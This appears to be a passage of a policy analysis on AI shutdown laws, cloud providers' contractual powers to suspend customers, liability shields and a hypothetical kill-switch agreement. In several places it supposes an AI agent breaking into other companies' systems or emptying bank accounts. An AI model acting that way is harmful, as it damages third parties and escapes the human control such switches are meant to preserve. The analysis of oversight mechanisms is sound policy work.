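Providers that sell hosted models could easily meet the technical requirement, as AWS showed when it cut off Fable 5 in June. AWS did so at Anthropic's request. The Act would mainly change who could give the instruction, because AWS could also receive an order directly.

### If a company refuses

Suppose the department orders the developer in the example to stop its chatbot, and the developer refuses. The department could start fining the developer only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing. The cloud provider could stop the chatbot in minutes by suspending the account, but if the provider only rents out the chips, the bill as introduced doesn't let the department order it to do so. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required some providers to have the switch but gave nobody the power to order its use.

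In a Brown University white paper published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A judge could, for example, order an unwilling data center operator to act, but getting that order would take time. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a clearer case against a covered company, because the Justice Department could sue as soon as it believed a violation was about to occur. The government would need some other legal basis to act against a provider the Act doesn't cover.

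The provider's willingness to cooperate is therefore very important. A provider asked to suspend a customer without a court order or a request from its own supplier would be in a harder position than AWS was in June. It would have to weigh the danger against the chance of a lawsuit, and neither bill protects it from being sued.

### Rival bills and early reactions

Congress had several competing proposals by autumn. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act of September 15 would direct the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on September 24, saying that humans must remain in control of complex AI systems. The Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name on September 16, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

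Security companies that spoke to ITPro were divided about whether a switch would work. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said AI now runs on phones, laptops and data center networks, so somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. That is true of AI in general, but the AI Kill Switch Act covers only very expensive models that large companies offer to others, and each company would have to stop only its own.

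Gary Barlet of Illumio worried that a shutdown without clear standards could disrupt businesses overnight. But he thought clear security rules could make companies more willing to invest in AI, because uncertainty is often a bigger obstacle than regulation. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said a required switch would let customers trust controls they could verify instead of relying on a vendor's assurances.

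There is some evidence that customers want a switch. Bhargava says companies are already asking AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts, so they can stop a system that misbehaves. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, the software company Kiteworks found that 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from this finding.

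These customers want to control the switch themselves, which is different from accepting one that the government controls. A hospital gains a safety feature if it can stop its own chatbot, but a federal order could shut the chatbot down when the hospital wants to use it. So the contracts Bhargava describes count against the claim that customers distrust every kill switch, but they don't show that customers would welcome the AI Kill Switch Act.

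Bhargava expects some opposition to the bill because the required features would be costly to build and existing systems may lack them. She is probably right about systems that combine several companies' models. For a developer that serves a model from its own account, stopping the model is already routine. Finer controls, such as disabling one capability without breaking the rest, are likely to be the expensive part.

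### Garman's case for engineering

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, gave the most prominent cloud industry response in a blog post on November 23, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* presents the post as an argument against kill switches, but Garman's own comparison is milder because it still includes an emergency brake. He wrote that drivers rely mainly on the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension to keep them safe, and that the emergency brake is "there as a last resort."

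Most of his advice is about what to do before anyone needs a kill switch. He said an AI agent should have no more access than the person operating it, and often much less. He also said developers should monitor their models continuously and test their controls under stress, since models sometimes behave unexpectedly. He compared a model to water that finds any crack in a house's foundation. These are good security practices and would prevent some incidents that a shutdown could only interrupt.

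Garman's argument is much weaker as a reason not to legislate, and he may not have meant it as one. According to TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), he wrote that the engineering work should happen "alongside the policy conversations." Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also compare it to brakes. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, says developers that can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Beall and Garman agree that a powerful system needs several controls, but they differ over whether the law should require a kill switch. Garman's comparison doesn't settle that, since the law requires cars to have brakes.

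AWS also sells its own tools for controlling AI agents. At its annual conference a week later, Garman announced new ones, including AWS IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials (ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026)). AWS earns revenue when customers choose these tools, while a government switch would bring it legal duties and possible interruptions.

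The same products could make a kill switch less damaging. If each agent has its own identity, the developer can withdraw one agent's credentials without suspending the whole account. A regulator could then ask for a much narrower shutdown, and the hospital might keep its chatbot.

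## Contract terms and legal protections that could answer the objections

Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act would protect a provider from a lawsuit by a customer it cut off. Cloud providers' standard contracts already reduce much of that risk, because they allow suspensions on broad grounds and make most of a customer's losses hard to recover. They offer less protection to customers, to outsiders such as the hospital in the earlier example, and to providers that give customer data to a government. American laws address similar problems for telephone companies, banks and defense suppliers, but Congress wrote none of them for AI shutdowns.

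### What cloud contracts already allow

Under its June 2026 terms, AWS (2026) can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. An AI agent breaking into another company's systems meets that test. AWS can also end a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities," so it doesn't need to wait for a court order.

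Microsoft's online terms for Azure, dated March 2019 and still posted in September 2026, are more lenient. Microsoft promises to suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service, and only for as long as the problem lasts.

Google Cloud (2025) gives customers 24 hours to fix a violation of its acceptable use policy. But a separate clause allows immediate suspension for breaking its usage restrictions, one of which is that customers must follow that policy. Read literally, the terms let Google suspend a customer for any violation of the policy without waiting 24 hours.

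| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Risk to AWS or any third party, possible liability, material breach | Misuse or another listed ground, if Microsoft reasonably believes it can't wait | Risk to Google's service or its customers, legal duty, breach of usage restrictions |
| Notice and reasons | Notice at the time | Notice beforehand unless urgent | Reasons on request, unless the law forbids it |
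| Limits on the suspension | None stated | Minimum necessary part and time | Ends when the cause is resolved |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Losses the customer can't claim | Lost revenue and profits, unavailability of the service | Lost revenue and profits, business interruption | Lost revenue, profits and goodwill |

A customer that rents thousands of chips would normally negotiate its own contract, perhaps with longer notice or better compensation. Most of those contracts are confidential, but negotiations are likely to start from the standard terms.

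The exclusions in these contracts are a bigger obstacle to compensation than the cap on damages. Suppose the developer in the earlier example now rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each. It pays about $263 million a year, so a cap of 12 months' fees would cover almost any short interruption. But most of what a developer loses when service stops is revenue, and all three contracts exclude claims for lost revenue.

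### Outages and suspensions

Cloud providers treat customers much more generously after an accidental outage than after a deliberate suspension. When a service falls below the promised uptime, the customer gets a service credit, which is a discount on future bills. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) sets the credit at 10, 30 or 100 percent of the monthly bill, depending on how long the machines were unavailable.

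A 72-hour outage in a 30-day month leaves uptime at 90 percent, which earns the customer the full credit. For 10,000 chips on ordinary hourly billing, the credit is worth about $19.4 million, which excludes the hours when the machines are down because AWS doesn't charge for them. If AWS instead suspends the customer for 72 hours under its contract, the customer gets no credit.

Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* gives customers a 25 percent credit for 90 percent uptime on a single machine, or a 100 percent credit if the outage affects all of a customer's machines across several zones. It excludes downtime caused by a customer's violation or by factors outside Google's control. A customer that Google suspended by mistake could argue that neither exclusion applies, but the argument would be weaker if Google had acted on a government order, which it could describe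 as outside its control. Microsoft (2025) also calculates credits as a percentage of fees and requires Azure customers to claim them within 60 days.

AWS reserves the right to bill customers for fees during a suspension, and says it may choose not to bill "unless your account is reinstated." An innocent customer would expect to be reinstated after a false alarm, and is therefore more likely to get a bill. AWS might waive the charge to keep a large customer happy, but the contract doesn't require it to.

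### Claims from outsiders

If an AI agent attacks other companies and the victims sue the cloud provider for failing to stop it, the provider can often pass the cost to the developer. AWS requires customers to indemnify it, or cover its losses and legal costs, when outsiders bring claims over the customer's use of the service. Google has a similar clause for claims arising from a customer's applications, and Microsoft has a narrower one for violations of its acceptable use policy. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to these indemnities. But the provider can recover only what the developer is able to pay, and a start-up whose agent caused $1 billion of damage would probably go bankrupt before covering the full amount.

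The hospital has no contract with the cloud provider, so the exclusions don't bind it. It would still have trouble suing, because American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses. A patient injured during the outage would have a stronger claim.

The contracts protect providers least when providers disclose customer data. AWS can close an account at a government's request, but it promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. Under a kill-switch agreement, AWS would therefore face more legal risk if it sent officials a copy of a suspicious model than if it only stopped the machines.

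### Parler's lawsuit against AWS

In January 2021, Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, challenged AWS's power to suspend customers. AWS had told Parler several times that users' posts violated AWS's policies, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. AWS suspended Parler, which had about 15 million accounts, after rioters attacked the US Capitol on January 6. Parler sued for breach of contract, antitrust violations and interference with its business, and asked the court to make AWS restore its service immediately.

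Parler argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach of contract. The federal district court in Seattle, in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), pointed to AWS's separate right to suspend or terminate immediately. Parler also hadn't denied that its users broke the rules. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service and rejected the idea that the public interest favored "obligating AWS to host the kind of abusive, violent content" at issue, as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

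The ruling didn't finally decide whether AWS had broken the contract. Rosenblatt (2021) noted in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that Parler could continue its lawsuit. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in state court instead.

A developer cut off over a false alarm would have a better case than Parler, because it could deny breaking any rule. The court would then have to decide whether AWS's determination was reasonable, which Parler's case didn't test. But suing probably wouldn't restore the developer's access in time. The judge took ten days to rule on Parler's emergency request, and a 72-hour cutoff would have ended a week before that ruling. AWS's current terms also require American customers to take most disputes to private arbitration, which makes it less likely that a court will settle the question publicly.

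### The wiretap law's model

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. It is still in force, and it addresses three questions that a kill-switch law would also raise: who pays for the equipment, how a company knows it has done enough to comply, and who operates the switch.

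Congress authorized $500 million to help carriers modify equipment they had installed by January 1, 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment. A carrier could ask the Federal Communications Commission to find that compliance wasn't reasonably achievable. If the commission agreed, the government had to pay the extra cost or accept the equipment as it was.

CALEA also has a safe harbor. A carrier that meets a published technical standard from an industry group complies with the law, even if police would have preferred a different design. A government agency that thinks the standard is inadequate can ask the commission to set a better one. An industry group could write a similar standard for cloud providers on stopping a named account within 15 minutes while preserving its data. A provider that met it wouldn't have to guess what a regulator wanted.

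The law also prevents police from starting a tap inside a carrier's premises on their own. They need legal authorization and the deliberate action of one of the carrier's employees. A kill-switch law could copy this by letting officials order a shutdown but leaving the provider's staff to carry it out. That would partly answer Nvidia's warning about remote switches, because a hacker who broke into a government agency still couldn't turn anything off.

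Equipment that qualifies for CALEA's safe harbor can still be insecure. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American carriers and might have accessed the systems the carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. The safe harbor also covers only the duty to have the wiretap capability, so a cloud provider with a similar safe harbor would need some other protection against a customer that sued over the capability's use.

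### Banks and emergency disclosures

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury and must not tell the customer. Since 1992, federal law has protected them from lawsuits over these reports, including claims for breach of contract. The law also covers voluntary reports. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have suspected wrongdoing in good faith to be protected.

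Banks have legal immunity when they report suspicious transactions, and similar immunity could protect a cloud provider that reported a large training run. It would do little for a provider that cut off the customer, because the banking law protects the report but not a decision to freeze or close the account. Banks also tend to report too much, because they risk a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but have little to lose from an unnecessary report. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. If cloud providers also reported too much, an AI regulator with a small staff could easily miss an important report.

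The Stored Communications Act, the privacy law behind the industry's main legal objection to the 2024 customer identification proposal, also protects providers. A provider that relies in good faith on a warrant, court order or statutory authorization has a complete defense to a lawsuit. It may also give information to the government without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. These provisions already apply to many cloud providers.

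The emergency exception would cover an agent tampering with hospital equipment, but probably not one emptying bank accounts. Congress could widen it to include a confirmed cyberattack by an AI agent. In an April 2024 letter published by CCIA, the trade associations asked the Commerce Department to clarify how its reporting rule would fit with the act. Clear authorization from Congress would have answered them better than any clarification from the department. As with the banking law, though, these defenses cover disclosure and wouldn't protect a provider that stopped a customer's machines.

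### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to protecting a provider for the cutoff itself. Section 707 shields a company from damages for anything that results from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider ordered to cut off a customer could therefore comply without first settling whether the order was valid.

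But a law that protects a company from liability doesn't necessarily reimburse it for settling a claim. Companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the US military helped pay $180 million to settle claims from veterans, and two of them then sued the government to recover their costs. They argued partly that section 707 showed an intention to protect them from such losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity." A provider that settled with an angry customer could likewise be unable to recover its costs from the government.

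Section 708 covers voluntary agreements, so it is more relevant to a kill-switch pact. It lets the government bring competitors together, under the supervision of antitrust officials, to plan for a threat to national defense. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against antitrust claims. It also has a defense against a contract claim if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency, though it must still try to limit the customer's losses. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical suppliers during the pandemic.

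Without the antitrust defense, cloud providers would risk a lawsuit for jointly refusing to serve a customer. Parler accused AWS of breaking antitrust law even though AWS had acted alone. If AWS, Microsoft and Google all cut off a developer under a private agreement, the developer would have an easier argument than Parler had.

Sections 707 and 708 of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, but the 2018 renewal extended the act's main power to issue orders only until September 30, 2025. Any order after that date depends on a further extension from Congress. That power mainly covers prioritizing defense contracts and allocating supplies, and a court might not accept that switching off a chatbot is a way of allocating computing power. A voluntary agreement under section 708 therefore looks safer, though nobody has tested one on AI.

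### Proposals for AI compute

Several researchers and trade groups have suggested protections specifically for AI compute. The 2024 draft rule's exemption for abuse-prevention programs was a kind of safe harbor. The associations behind the CCIA letter wanted the department to strengthen it by developing best practices with industry, such as checking customers when they open accounts, analyzing risk based on behavior, and responding quickly to incidents. This approach resembles CALEA's use of industry standards. But the exemption would have protected providers only from the identification rules, so a customer could still have sued over a cutoff.

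In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Kevin Allison and Paul Triolo (2024) suggest that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other under agreed rules. American cloud providers would only confirm that the developer had reported. A French developer using Microsoft's cloud would send its plans to the French government, and Microsoft wouldn't routinely send them to the US government. This is a sensible answer to customers' privacy concerns, but it needs a treaty or something close to one, and Allison and Triolo acknowledge that bringing in China would be hard.

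CNAS's proposal to reward chip makers with easier exports needs no treaty. The government already makes a similar trade through the monthly-report exemption in the November 2026 export rule, which eases exports in exchange for information. So far it has offered this trade only to American companies.

| Protection | Closest version for AI compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Exemption for abuse-prevention programs in the 2024 draft rule | Proposed, apparently never in force |
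| Faster exports for monitored chips | Monthly-report exemption for American-owned data centers | In force |
| Looser export rules for secure chips | Recommendations under the Chip Security Act | In a bill |
| Independent checks | Audits or outside certification of chip locations in the June 2026 amendment | In a bill |
| Approval by several parties | Chip licenses that need several signatures | Suggested by researchers |
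| Court review | Appeals court review under the AI Kill Switch Act | In a bill |
| Expiry date | One-year limit on account restrictions in the 2024 draft rule | Proposed, apparently never in force |
| Indemnity or government compensation for a cutoff | None in either shutdown bill | An analogy with other laws |

Compensation for mistaken cutoffs is the most obvious omission, perhaps partly because federal agencies generally can't promise unlimited payments without approval from Congress. A government indemnity would therefore need its own statute, or at least a fixed limit and money already set aside for it.

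### A worked agreement

The following hypothetical agreement shows how these terms and protections could work together. The parties are a cloud provider, the developer with 10,000 chips and the US government, and Congress has set aside money for payments. In this example, one of the developer's AI agents appears to be breaking into other companies' systems.

Under the agreement, the provider may stop the chips if evidence from outside the workload, such as network logs and victims' reports, links an active attack to the developer's account. A model's capabilities are not grounds for a shutdown, because the provider can't judge them, and neither are sanctions or diplomatic disputes. These grounds are much narrower than AWS's right to suspend anyone who might expose it to liability.

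The developer gets the first 30 minutes to stop the agent, since it can probably do so without shutting down the hospital's chatbot. If the developer fails, the provider may suspend the affected machines for up to six hours on its own judgment. A longer suspension needs confirmation from both a government cyber agency and an independent technical reviewer whom all parties have chosen in advance. Only the provider's staff operate the controls, as under CALEA.

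**Notice.** The provider tells the developer at the moment of cutoff and gives written reasons within six hours. The developer must warn its own customers and, where possible, keep critical ones running on an older model elsewhere. Without that warning, a hospital might learn about the shutdown only when its chatbot stopped answering.

**Preserved data.** The provider keeps the model, stored data and logs for 90 days without reading them, the same initial period for which the government can ask a provider to preserve records under the Stored Communications Act. This clause matters because AWS normally keeps a customer's data for 30 days after a contract ends, but makes no such promise when it terminates one at a government's request. If the developer saves a training run's progress every hour, the cutoff destroys at most an hour of work, or $30,000 of chip time.

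**Appeal.** The independent reviewer hears the developer's case within 24 hours and can end the suspension. The suspension expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. A quick appeal saves money. Renting 10,000 chips costs $720,000 a day, so the week-long wait possible under the AI Kill Switch Act would cost about $5 million.

If the cutoff was justified, the developer pays the rent as usual. If it was a mistake, the government pays the rent and compensates the developer and its customers for documented losses, up to ten times the rent. A cutoff counts as a mistake if the developer's account wasn't the source of an attack. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone was harmed, because a successful cutoff prevents the harm that would have justified it.

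The provider is immune from lawsuits if it follows these steps with reasonable care. It loses that protection if, for example, it ignores obvious evidence that the attack came from another account.

### Who pays for a 72-hour cutoff

The lost rent is $2.16 million, for 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each over 72 hours. The other losses depend on the business. If the developer loses $10 million in sales and refunds, and the hospital and the developer's other customers lose another $5 million, the total is $17.16 million, of which rent is about an eighth.

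| Arrangement | Justified cutoff | Mistaken cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Today's standard contracts | The provider or the developer bears the $2.16 million, depending on billing. The developer and its customers bear their own $15 million | Much the same, because the exclusions block most of the developer's claim |
| Government indemnity for the provider | The government covers the provider's rent and legal costs. The others bear their $15 million | The same, except that the government also pays any damages the provider owes |
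| Statutory immunity for the provider | The same as today, but nobody can sue the provider | The same, even if the provider was careless, unless the law requires reasonable care |
| The worked agreement | The developer pays the $2.16 million. It and its customers bear their own losses | The government pays all $17.16 million |

A government promise to indemnify cloud providers would do little for the developers who are their customers. An indemnity covers what the provider legally owes, and under today's contracts the provider owes almost nothing for lost sales, so the government might pay mostly legal fees. To help an innocent customer, an agreement has to provide for paying the customer directly or remove the contract's exclusions of liability for lost sales.

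Even when the cutoff is justified, the hospital can be left to bear its own losses despite having done nothing wrong. It could claim them from the developer if their contract allowed it, but developers limit their liability too. Requiring the developer to carry insurance would probably help the hospital more than adding another clause to the cloud provider's contract.

Compensation for rare mistakes wouldn't have to cost much. If mistakes on this scale happened once a year across a million rented chips, a fee of a fifth of a cent per chip per hour would cover them by raising about $17.5 million a year. The fee would be less than 0.1 percent of a $3 hourly rental price. This calculation depends heavily on how often mistakes happen and how many customers they affect. A false alarm that shut down a whole data center could use up the money in a day.

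### How immunity affects care

Full immunity would make providers less careful. Suppose better checks cost $200,000 for each serious alert and cut the chance of a mistaken cutoff from 10 percent to 5 percent. On average, they would prevent about $860,000 in combined losses to everyone affected, far more than they cost. But a provider with full immunity would lose only rent in a mistaken cutoff, so the checks would save it just $108,000 on average, and it would do better financially to skip them. If it could bill the developer for the suspended time, the checks would save it nothing.

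Providers already have reason to be careful, since a customer they cut off by mistake may leave. A condition of reasonable care would add a legal reason. The condition would have to be clear, because a provider worried about how a jury would interpret "reasonable" might hesitate during a real attack. Published standards like CALEA's would help, since a provider could prove it had followed an agreed checklist.

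Chip makers would need a different protection. Their main risk in building an off-switch into chips is that it could malfunction and stop a customer's machines when nobody ordered a shutdown. The customer could then sue over a defective product, and a law that protects companies for obeying orders wouldn't help. A safe harbor for chips that met a published standard might help. Even so, a hardware flaw could affect every chip of the same design, so the losses could easily be too large for the chip maker or an insurer to cover.

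### Foreign courts, trust and rivals

A US statute can protect a provider only in American courts. Section 708's contract defense is limited to "any Federal or State court," so a French developer could still sue in France if its contract allowed it, just as Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi over a suspension linked to European sanctions. Under European data protection law, an American order alone also isn't enough reason to hand over personal data. AWS already gives customers in the European Union better terms than American customers, because its limits on liability don't cover gross negligence or willful misconduct there.

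An international agreement could make each government responsible for orders to providers in its own territory. If the US wanted to cut off a French developer's chips in Paris, it would ask France to order the shutdown, and French law would protect the provider that obeyed. This extra step could take too long in a fast-moving attack unless the two governments had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

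Compensation also wouldn't satisfy a customer whose fear is political. Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that foreign governments might distrust an American power to order cutoffs if nobody understood how Washington made its decisions. A European ministry that depends on Microsoft wants assurance that its service will continue during a dispute with the US, which money paid afterward can't provide. Narrow triggers, an independent reviewer and automatic expiry address the fear more directly, but they work only if the US government keeps to them under pressure. It could still bypass the agreement with an export order, as it did with Anthropic.

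An agreement also wouldn't bind companies that don't sign it. A pact among AWS, Microsoft and Google would cover much of the world's cloud computing, since the three had about two-thirds of the world market for renting basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. But Alibaba, Huawei and many neoclouds would remain outside and could advertise that they had no kill switch. The US could pass a law requiring American neoclouds to join. It has some leverage over foreign neoclouds through Nvidia's chips, as the November export rule shows, but very little over a data center in China that runs on Huawei's chips.
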